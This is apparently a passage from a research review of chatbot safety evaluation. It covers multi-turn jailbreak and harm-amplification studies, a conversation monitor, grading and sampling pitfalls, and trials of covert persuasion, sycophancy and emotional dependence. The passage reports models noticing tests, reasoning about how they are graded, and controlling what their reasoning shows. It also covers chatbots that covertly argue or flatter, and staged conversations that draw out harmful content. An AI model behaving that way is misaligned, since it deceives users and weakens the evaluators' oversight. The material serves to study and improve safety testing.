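The margins of error give away roughly how many conversations Anthropic ran. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent conversations, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Opus 4.8 scored 58% with a margin of 14 points, so:

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.58 \times 0.42}{0.14^2} \approx 48$$

This assumes that the margins are 95% intervals. The election tests suggest that they are. Anthropic says those tests used 120 conversations, and for a score of 91% the formula then predicts a margin of 5 points, which matches the card's figure for claude.ai. By the same formula, the margin of 0.20 points on Opus 5's single-prompt self-harm score implies roughly 7,000 graded replies.

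About fifty conversations are enough to show that the gap is large. Opus 5's margin of 9 points implies about a hundred conversations, and even the top of its range, 78%, is far below 99%. But fifty are too few to rank the models. Opus 4.7 scored 44% and Opus 4.8 scored 58%, each with a margin of 14 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are versions of one model with different safeguards, scored 58% and 54% without a system prompt.

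In July, Opus 4.8 scored 61% and Opus 5 scored 69%. Anthropic would need about 550 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Simulated users don't need to be recruited or paid, so a larger test seems well worth the cost.

Perfect scores need particularly careful interpretation when a test is small. Anthropic's September card gives Fable 5 a score of 100% on self-harm conversations on claude.ai, up from 96% in the July card. The test has 48 conversations, so the scores differ by only two. A model that fails 6% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 48.

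The true uncertainty is probably larger than the margins. Anthropic produced the 120 election conversations by running each of 12 scenarios ten times with different personas and lengths. Ten versions of one scenario are likely to go wrong in similar ways, so they provide less information than ten unrelated conversations. If the self-harm tests also reuse scenarios, the same applies to them.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

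Anthropic describes its simulated user as trying to steer the model gradually towards a harmful outcome. Some real people do this, but most people in distress aren't trying to get a chatbot to fail. In that respect the test is harsher than ordinary use, which is reasonable for a test meant to find weaknesses.

A test with a simulated user may be too easy in other respects. A language model playing the user tends to write fluent, complete messages that stick to the subject, while a frightened teenager might send four words, disappear for two days, and come back with a joke that only makes sense to someone who remembers the first message. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was slightly less reliable than its predecessor at recognising coded or indirect references to suicide and self-harm, and a simulated user who explains everything clearly would seldom expose that weakness.

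Another problem is that Claude plays the user, answers the user and grades the result. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi objected that Anthropic's testing is increasingly automated, with Claude doing most of the evaluation of Claude. If Claude models share a blind spot, the simulated user may never probe it and the grader may not notice it. The policy experts who read the transcripts provide some protection, but they can only read conversations that the simulated user produced.

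Outsiders can test models over whole conversations with Petri, an audit tool that Anthropic released as open-source software in 2025. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. One model then plays the user, makes up the results of any software tools that the tested model tries to use, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Another model scores the transcript. Anthropic used Petri for external comparisons in its Opus 4.8 system card.

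Petri users can replace Claude with another company's model as auditor or judge and check whether the results change. Outsiders cannot do this with the conversation scores in the system cards, which come from an internal tool. The drawback of an open tool is that later models may be trained on its published scenarios before being tested on them.

### Whether Claude notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. It could recognise a simulated conversation from messages that are too tidy, or from a user who escalates a little at every turn. To reduce this problem, a 2026 update to Petri screens the auditor's messages for realism.

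Researchers can look for test awareness in the model's written reasoning, which may include comments that a situation looks artificial. They can also find the pattern of activity inside the network associated with the idea of being tested, suppress it, and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Anthropic ran the second kind of experiment on Opus 4.8. Overall, it reported "some concerning hints" of test awareness, along with a tendency to reason about how the model's outputs would be graded. Both appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour.

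That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. The written reasoning may also be getting less informative. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, was one of the best it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. If such a model never mentions a test, that is weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

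Test awareness would usually make scores too high, so it can't explain the low ones. Fable 5.1 failed 40% of its self-harm test conversations without a system prompt, whether or not it detected that they were tests. Test awareness is more of a concern for high scores, such as its 100% on child safety on claude.ai. Anthropic could check those scores by applying the same rubric to real conversations, with suitable privacy protections, because real users' messages contain no signs of a test.

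## Experiments that ask for the same thing at once and in stages

Claude's single-prompt and conversation scores come from different requests and different marking rules, so the gap between them has several possible causes. A better-controlled experiment keeps the harmful aim the same and changes only how the user asks for it. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) did this with the HarmAmp benchmark and found a very large gap. Similar experiments have found smaller gaps, and in one the models became more cautious when the request came in stages.

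### HarmAmp

Guo and colleagues started with harmful requests from two single-prompt benchmarks, HarmBench and Hex-Phi. A request qualified only if a model could add something that a web search would not, the result would be usable rather than general information, and the job naturally fell into at least three stages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied these criteria and rewrote many of the requests that failed them, and the researchers checked its work. They discarded a quarter of the harmful requests. The final set has 432 harmful scenarios across twelve risk categories, plus 446 harmless ones that look sensitive, to measure over-refusal.

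Each scenario comes with a plan of about four steps. Its annotations describe the user's skill and motives, the product the user wants, and the main way a model would make the user more dangerous. In 64% of the plans, the model supplies expertise the user lacks. In 23% it turns facts about a particular target into something the user can act on, and in 13% it scales up a scheme that already works. The organiser of an influence operation usually needs this last kind of help, since almost anyone can write one fake comment but few people have time to write three hundred.

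The researchers set aside 132 of the harmful scenarios for the test and tried each one in two ways. In the first, the model received the whole harmful objective in a single query. In the second, a simulated user followed the plan step by step and wrote each message in response to the model's last reply. A classifier, WildGuard, then judged whether the model had produced harmful content. The table gives the share of scenarios in which it had, along with results for TrajSafe, a monitor the researchers built as a remedy.

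| Model | Harmful, one query | Harmful, staged conversation | Harmful, staged, with TrajSafe | Harmless requests refused, without and with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% | 9.85% | 8.90%, 11.64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% | 0.76% | 21.23%, 21.92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% | 0.76% | 12.33%, 15.07% |

GPT-5-mini produced nothing harmful in response to the single queries but failed in 19 of the 132 conversations. Qwen3-4B failed on one single query and in 56 conversations. Both models are small and, by late 2026, old, so these rates are probably a poor guide to how the latest models would do.

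The design also makes a large gap between the single-query and staged results more likely. Guo and colleagues selected scenarios that need several stages, so the result applies to harmful projects, not one-off harmful questions. The single query also states the whole aim openly, while the staged user can reveal it a piece at a time. A model might therefore refuse the query but help with the pieces without drifting at all. That would be closer to composition, although not every reply would pass a safety check, because WildGuard still had to find something harmful in what the model wrote.

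### A monitor that follows the conversation

TrajSafe is a small, separate language model that reads the conversation as it develops. Before each reply, it can give the assistant a private instruction, though most of the time it gives none. The instruction might be to ask what the information is for, leave out certain details, steer towards a safer goal, or refuse.

Guo and colleagues trained the monitor by reinforcement learning. At each turn the monitor tried two different instructions, and the conversation continued separately under each to compare the results. Half of the reward depended on how safe the conversation turned out. The other half was for restraint, and the monitor received all of it for staying silent with harmless users and stepping in only once or twice with harmful ones.

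In one test conversation, a parent asked about monitoring a 16-year-old's text messages, sometimes covertly and sometimes through ordinary parental controls. TrajSafe intervened on the two requests for covert monitoring but not on the other three.

With the monitor, Llama and Qwen did no worse in staged conversations than they had on single queries. The best competing filter on Llama, gpt-oss-safeguard, left 29.55% of the conversations harmful and led the model to refuse 55% of harmless requests. That filter also had the full conversation history, so access to it was not enough by itself.

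TrajSafe had an advantage on HarmAmp because it was trained on other scenarios from that benchmark, so the researchers also tested it on tasks from a different benchmark, AgentHarm. There it cut Llama's rate from 73% to 15%, compared with 33% for the best filter. TrajSafe added about a third to the time per turn. It also slightly lowered the models' accuracy on a general knowledge test, mostly in law and medicine, where it could mistake an exam question about a patient for a real consultation.

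The harmful users in these tests were all simulated and weren't trying to evade the monitor. TrajSafe also works within a single conversation, so a person who spread a project over several would probably evade it.

### Fifty-one replies in a row

HarmAmp conversations are short. The September 2026 experiment by Salmani and Lewis used much longer ones, in which a simulated user kept pressing one harmful request. They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. For each model and request, they ran 2,500 conversations of 51 replies, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 rated every reply.

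They also ran a more exhaustive version over six replies. The model wrote two alternative replies at every turn and the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each, which produced 2,048 paths through one conversation. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. This makes it less likely that a few unlucky conversations caused the decline.

Safety began to fall around the second reply. On the request for medical advice, the share of Llama's replies that the classifier rated safe fell from 100% at the first reply to 43% at the sixth, then to 22% at the fifty-first. For all three models and both requests, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total fall had happened by the sixth reply. A developer with a limited budget would probably learn more from many conversations of six to ten replies than from a few very long ones.

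The share of safe replies also varied with the subject of the request. At the end of the long conversations, 36% to 44% of replies about weapons were safe, compared with 15% to 28% of replies about medical treatment. Perhaps the models keep to limits less reliably on a subject where some help is normal.

Llama Guard kept rating replies after the first unsafe one, so if a model gives one unsafe reply and then continues the same way, every later turn also counts as unsafe. The decline may therefore reflect both a growing chance that the model has given at least one unsafe reply and a tendency to keep giving them once it has. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future tests also measure the time to the first unsafe reply and whether the model recovers, which would help to separate these two effects.

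### Conversations that make models more cautious

An earlier conversation can also make a model less willing to help. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 150 real cybersecurity questions from a public forum, split equally among benign, ambiguous and high-risk. They asked eight models these questions, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, either directly or after a prewritten conversation. They graded one reply in each case, so the conversation gave the model no extra chances to fail.

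One experiment kept the final question identical and changed only the invented conversation before it. When asked the ambiguous questions directly, the models fully helped 75% of the time. That rose to 81% after a history in which the assistant had already agreed to the same request, and fell to 58% after a history of refusals. This supports the idea that models continue in the direction of their earlier replies, though here past refusals had about three times as much effect as past agreement.

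In another experiment, the conversation worked through the task in stages before asking for a further version of the result. Full help fell from 74% to 57%, the opposite of what HarmAmp would suggest, although GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to help. In many of the new refusals, the models mentioned the earlier dialogue. But full help also fell on benign questions, from 199 of 200 replies to 180.

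The most likely reason the results differ from HarmAmp's is that the staged conversations kept the original request in view, so the user's goal was clear from the start. The scripts were also fixed, while HarmAmp's simulated user could adjust to each reply, and the models were newer. Any of these differences could matter, but we can't tell which do from these two studies.

*DailySafe* provides further evidence that current models use earlier messages when they respond. For 60 of its everyday cases, the researchers edited one earlier user message to keep or remove a danger, and left the final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies unchanged. In one case, a user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and the vehicle is 2.26 metres high in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. Claude Opus 5.5 went along with the plan in 3% of trials when the danger was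 present and 73% when it was not. For GPT-6 Sol, the figures were 17% and 85%. These users meant no harm and put no pressure on the models, so the result doesn't show how the models would respond to users who did.

### Which model is safer?

A buyer who compares models using single prompts may choose the wrong one, because conversations can lower some models' scores more than others. HarmAmp's three models rank in the same order in both conditions, but with more models the order tends to change.

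*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* is the most useful comparison because it tests 13 open-weight models on both 715 single prompts and 100 conversations of four user messages each. The models ranked broadly similarly on the two tests (correlation 0.73), but GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on single prompts to first in conversations, while InternLM2.5-20B fell from first to third.

GLM-4-32B, the model with the best overall score, still gave responses that made the risk worse in six of the ten conversations where the user first built up a relationship with the chatbot and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. Those ten conversations are a tenth of the test, so a good overall score can easily hide the problem. A company that makes a companion app for teenagers should probably care more about those ten than about the other ninety.

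The two parts of the adolescent benchmark contain different scenarios, so the aim is not held fixed between them. Some of the reordering of models may come from the change of subject, and some may be chance, since there were only 100 conversations. The automatic judge was also stricter than a human. The two disagreed on 40 of 150 items, and the judge gave the lower score on 38 of those. Stricter scoring would make all the models look worse, but it would change their order only if the judge was stricter with some models than with others.

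*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. It found that multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single prompts against some models, by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and less often against others, by 35 points for Amazon's Nova Lite.

### More replies give more chances to fail

The main objection to these comparisons is that a conversation gives a model extra chances to fail, as in Claude's tests. But repeating a single prompt also gives it extra chances, because a model's replies vary from one run to the next. Someone who sends the same harmful prompt five times may get four refusals and one answer.

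There is good evidence that one reply per prompt is too few. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing with a single reply misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and recommended at least three replies to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers sent each of 313 harmful queries 10,000 times. Depending on the model, 6 to 60 times as many queries produced at least one harmful reply as in a test with one reply per query. Repeating the queries could also change the models' ranking, even without a multi-turn conversation.

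Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the fullest case that such differences can mislead. An earlier study they examine reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but it took the best of 392 replies per prompt for its own attack and a single reply for the rival. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time.

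Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each, with a setting that makes replies more random, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 elaborate methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Some prompts were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so the 83% figure doesn't measure danger. But it suggests that repeating a plain prompt can achieve much of the success that researchers have credited to elaborate methods.

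Their argument concerns repeated sampling in general, and they did not test it on conversations. It closely fits the results of *SAGE* (2025), which tested seven older models, including GPT-4o, using the same starting requests as single prompts and as the basis for conversations. The overall defect rate was 3.39% for single prompts and 6.69% for conversations. Two independent attempts, each with a 3.39% chance of a defect, would produce at least one defect 6.67% of the time. If the 6.69% is a share of whole conversations, one extra attempt would be enough to explain the gap.

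HarmAmp's gap is too big for that, at least for two of its models. Suppose that a staged conversation gives the user five replies. If Llama-3.1-8B had an independent 9.85% chance of failing on each, the chance of at least one failure would be:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0985)^5 \approx 0.40$$

The observed rate was 86%. Repeating the single query would probably produce a rate below 40%, because failures tend to cluster in certain scenarios and repeating the query rarely helps in the others. If attempts were independent, Llama would need about 19 to reach 86%, and Qwen3-4B about 73 to reach its 42%.

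The result for GPT-5-mini is less clear. It had no failures in 132 single queries, but a model with a true failure rate of 2.2% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. At 2.2% per reply, the chance of at least one failure in five replies would be about 11%, not far below the 14% that Guo and colleagues observed. Extra attempts could therefore account for most of the gap for GPT-5-mini, the best-defended of the three models.

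Extra replies also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that unchanged harmful prompts rarely succeeded on a single try, but that reported success rates were much higher over 100 repetitions. The result depended heavily on the grading method, and some methods gave high scores to incoherent replies that did not answer the request. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one reply in 63% of sets of 100. For sets of five, the figure is 5%, so grader error matters much more for heavy repetition than for short conversations.

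### What a fair comparison would hold equal

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that success rates for one attempt, many attempts and a conversation measure different things, and that testers should choose the number of attempts before they begin. The simplest improvement to HarmAmp would be to send the single query five times, each in a fresh chat, and compare the results with those from a conversation of five replies.

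Even then, the conversation would have an advantage, because its user can learn from each reply. The researchers could therefore add a condition in which the simulated user rewrites the query after each refusal but always starts a new chat, so that only the user would remember the earlier attempts. If the conversation still produced more harm, the likely reason would be the model's access to the chat history.

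The comparison should also use the same standard of success for single and staged requests. One reply with a complete harmful plan is worse than five replies with a fragment each, unless the fragments add up to the same plan. A grader could combine the five replies and judge the result against the product named in the HarmAmp scenario. Chouldechova and colleagues add that testers should check the grader's errors separately for each model and each method, since one model's style may cause more grading errors than another's.

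These experiments need a separate control for conversation length. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), a study of factual questions, includes one. The researchers pressed models over several turns to accept a wrong answer, then measured how much of the effect remained after a reset. They compared this with neutral conversations that had the same number of turns. The lingering effect was 0.303 after pressure and −0.007 after neutral conversation, so length alone had almost no effect. Salmani and Lewis could add the same control to their experiment.

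If extra attempts explained the whole gap, the harmful replies would be just as harmful, but developers could find them by sending each single prompt twenty times, which is cheaper than simulating conversations and easier to repeat. If the gap remains after a fair comparison, as Llama's and Qwen's probably would, repeating single prompts will miss failures that occur only in conversation.

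## Trials that follow chatbot users for weeks

A transcript shows only what the model wrote, so researchers have to measure the user to detect a cumulative effect. Ibrahim and colleagues note in their 2024 proposal that finding manipulative language in a reply does not show that it changed anyone's decision.

They suggest that researchers start by choosing a use of a model and a harm it could cause. The harm may be to a stranger, as when someone plans an attack with a model's help, or to the user, who leans on a sympathetic chatbot and puts off seeing a professional. It may also be to someone the user never meant to hurt, such as a job applicant whom a manager rejects on a model's biased advice. The researchers then write down how they expect the model's behaviour to affect people, and use this to decide what to vary and measure. In a trial of flattery, for example, they might vary how readily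 the chatbot agrees with users, then measure how satisfied those users are with their friends and whether they act on the chatbot's advice.

Researchers still have to choose how to involve people. Chat logs show real behaviour at huge scale, but companies hold most of them, and logs alone rarely show what caused what. Controlled trials can show causes, but they are expensive and somewhat artificial. Simulated users are useful when an experiment on real people would be unethical, such as one on children's attachment to chatbots. But simulated users have no real friendships that could suffer, so researchers still have to check the results against real people.

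### Eight weeks of covert argument

The most direct test of a slow, hidden effect is a study of political persuasion, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app. They invited almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to join, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants just got used to the service and received small payments for tasks such as planning a trip.

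The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,106 people used an ordinary chatbot and 1,422 used one with a hidden instruction to argue against their views. The other 632 also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation as part of the final survey.

The subject was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and AI. The covert chatbot argued against whichever position the user had held on the policy beforehand. Its instructions allowed it to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally.

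The main outcome was the average answer to three survey questions about the policy, each on a five-point scale. The table shows the shift towards the side the chatbot argued for. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers vary.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift in points on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
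| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words about the policy, per conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect on attitudes was statistically significant, though only just, and the range for the hypothetical vote includes zero.

Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots are very persuasive once a persuasive conversation starts, but that such conversations are rare in ordinary use, so experiments that pay people to sit through one probably overstate the danger to democracy. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, and users would be more likely to notice. Some users noticed even this restrained version, and the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The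 researchers still don't call covert persuasion harmless, since even a small effect could matter in a close election.

### Why the covert chatbot did so little

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% of the group never saw the chatbot mention basic income.

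A test before the experiment had suggested much higher exposure. When the researchers replayed 100 real opening messages, the chatbot raised the policy in 30% of conversations when told to support it and 23% when told to oppose it. Those messages came from the first four weeks, when some paid tasks involved looking up economic data, which may explain the higher rates. A developer relying on that test would have greatly overestimated how often users encounter the argument.

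Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, their average shift was about:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067 \text{ SD}$$

That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views changed no more. The effect also didn't grow over the weekly surveys. If the remarks had been adding up, at least one of these results would probably have been different.

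The effect of each remark may have worn off before the next one came. People in the covert group averaged only 1.2 persuasive conversations in eight weeks. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who had discussed something relevant within a day of the final survey, compared with 0.059 SD among those who had within a week, although the researchers caution that these groups were not random.

The effect faded more clearly in an earlier pilot on the same service. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced account of it. Praise shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD at first and 0.10 SD three weeks later. After nine weeks the effect was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

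So the main experiment is good evidence about occasional side remarks on a subject the user did not choose, but much weaker evidence about flattery or emotional dependence, where exposure is far more frequent. For example, someone who tells a chatbot about every quarrel with her sister brings up the subject herself and has a whole conversation about it each time.

### What remains of one conversation months later

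The researchers measured the 21-point shift straight after the conversation. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the shift would have lasted.

The best available guide is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

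AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. It beat the other groups by more. The debaters then had eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and still lost by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p.

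These large effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

If the 21-point shift on basic income faded in the same proportion, about 3 points would remain. The comparison is rough because the policies and measures differ, but it suggests that the gap between covert and open persuasion might be much smaller after several months. Still, eight weeks of covert argument did less than one short conversation, so an effect that builds up slowly isn't necessarily large. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated persuasive conversations sustain or compound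 the effect, which neither set of experiments tested.

### Loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied users' social lives in a trial completed before the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. In total, 981 people finished the trial.

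On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Because every group used a chatbot, the researchers could not separate its effect from other influences, such as the holidays. For the same amount of daily use, people in the voice groups were a little less lonely and less dependent than those in the text group, though these advantages faded among people who used the chatbot longer. People in the groups that had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose what to talk about. The differences were small, at most 0.04 points in loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4.

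The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores. An increase of one standard deviation in daily use was associated with 0.10 points more dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, and 0.03 points more loneliness.

This does not show that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned the format and topic, but participants chose how long to talk. A man whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and adjusting for his loneliness at the start would not remove that effect. A trial could test whether heavy use causes loneliness by setting a daily time limit for a random half of its participants.

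Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest users averaged no more than 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

Even the comparison between voice and text is less reliable than random assignment would suggest. People used the chatbot for longer when it had a voice, averaging 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people with the same daily use can therefore reintroduce differences that random assignment removed, because someone who types for six minutes may be keener on chatbots than someone who talks for six.

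A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers on more than three million real conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. It too found that very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. If harm is concentrated in that group, an average over everyone in a trial could easily hide it.

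### Newer trials of warm and flattering chatbots

The strongest evidence that repeated use matters comes from a four-week trial of 2,028 British adults. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to eager for friendship. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers can add to a model's internal activity in measured amounts. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

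In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. Their interest in having an AI companion in future also rose by about 6 points, while a single conversation had no detectable effect on this a month later. A developer who relied on the first conversation would have overestimated the warm versions' lasting appeal and missed the growing attachment.

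There are reasons for caution. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to have one conversation or twenty. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot. The chatbot's warmth had no discernible effect on participants' emotional or social health.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

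People in the flattering group were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with others. They were also more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice, and nearly as likely to turn to it as to friends and family. This tendency appeared early and held steady, so it doesn't look like a harm that builds slowly. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions and 55% chose to continue with the flattering one, which helps explain why the April 2025 update got such high user approval.

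Evidence on dedicated companion apps is thinner. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. But the trial had only 183 participants, so it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

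Memory might make these effects stronger, but the results so far are mixed. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Those whose chatbot used personal information sought advice and shared information differently from the others. Kirk and colleagues found that access to earlier conversations made little difference to most of the outcomes they measured.

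### Cost, drop-out and ethics

Small effects require large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups needs about this many people in each:

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, like the drop in social satisfaction among flattered users, requires about 390 people per group, while detecting one of 0.034 SD requires about 13,600. Velez and colleagues needed far fewer because they could adjust for up to six earlier measurements of each person's views on basic income. By a rough calculation, this adjustment helped as much as recruiting about four times as many participants.

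Researchers also have to pay participants. In the covert persuasion trial, each person could earn up to $56 for the eight weeks and the final survey, which would have totaled about $177,000 if everyone had earned the maximum. The OpenAI and MIT trial paid $100 to each person who finished. These sums are small for a large AI company, but they don't include staff or software.

Drop-out is a more serious problem because the people who leave may be the ones the chatbot affected most. The results of the OpenAI and MIT trial include only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who missed three days in a row or returned surveys late. Later trials kept more of their participants. In the covert persuasion trial, 81% of each group answered the final survey, and 89% of participants completed Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial.

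Payment keeps people in a trial, but it can hide what they would do without it. The covert group said they were less willing to keep using the chatbot, yet they sent about as many messages as everyone else. They earned $4 for every week with at least ten conversations, so the trial can't show how many would have stopped using an ordinary product.

Ethical limits make the worst harms the hardest to study. Velez and colleagues warned participants that they might see persuasive material but did not name the subject, because that would have spoiled the experiment. In the social media pilot, the chatbot had instructions to stop arguing its case if a user showed signs of distress. That was clearly right, but the pilot therefore could not show what happens when a chatbot keeps arguing with someone in crisis.

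Rare harms would be hard to detect even without such safeguards. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimated, a trial of 2,000 people would include only one or two of them. A trial can find no average effect on mental health and still provide almost no evidence about whether chatbots make psychosis worse.

### Models change faster than trials finish

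By the time a trial's results are published, the model it tested may be out of date. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. By September 2026, OpenAI had reached GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update of April 2025 after only days, so even a three-week trial would have finished too late to inform that decision.

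Long trials are better used to study a behaviour that many models share. Kirk and colleagues had a model score how strongly 100 models sought a relationship with the user in their replies to 100 test prompts, then placed those models on the same scale as their dial. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, while attachment peaked at 0.5. Before launch, a developer could score a new model the same way, using single prompts, and use the trial's results to judge whether it was moving towards the level that produced the most attachment.

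In their 2024 proposal, Ibrahim and colleagues recommended first showing in human trials that a pattern of model behaviour does harm, then using a cheap test to look for that pattern in new models. This assumes that people respond to a new model's warmth as they did to the old one's, so researchers would have to repeat the trials from time to time.

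## Influence campaigns run through Claude in 2025 and 2026

The people in those trials talked to a chatbot themselves, but the people affected by an influence operation may never use one. They see a news site, a post on X or a video on Facebook, and only the operator talks to the model.

The company that runs a model can read what operators type into it, which outside researchers rarely can. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, all of which the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) called the report, released on 10 September, the company's most detailed account of misuse. The operators used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos.

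To learn what happened after the material left Claude, Anthropic's investigators relied on public searches, data from other companies and press reports.

### Seventy news sites and one advertising firm

In mid-2025, someone in France registered about 70 news domains within ten weeks. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, with articles signed by reporters who did not exist, and each had a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, commented on the articles and shared them. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

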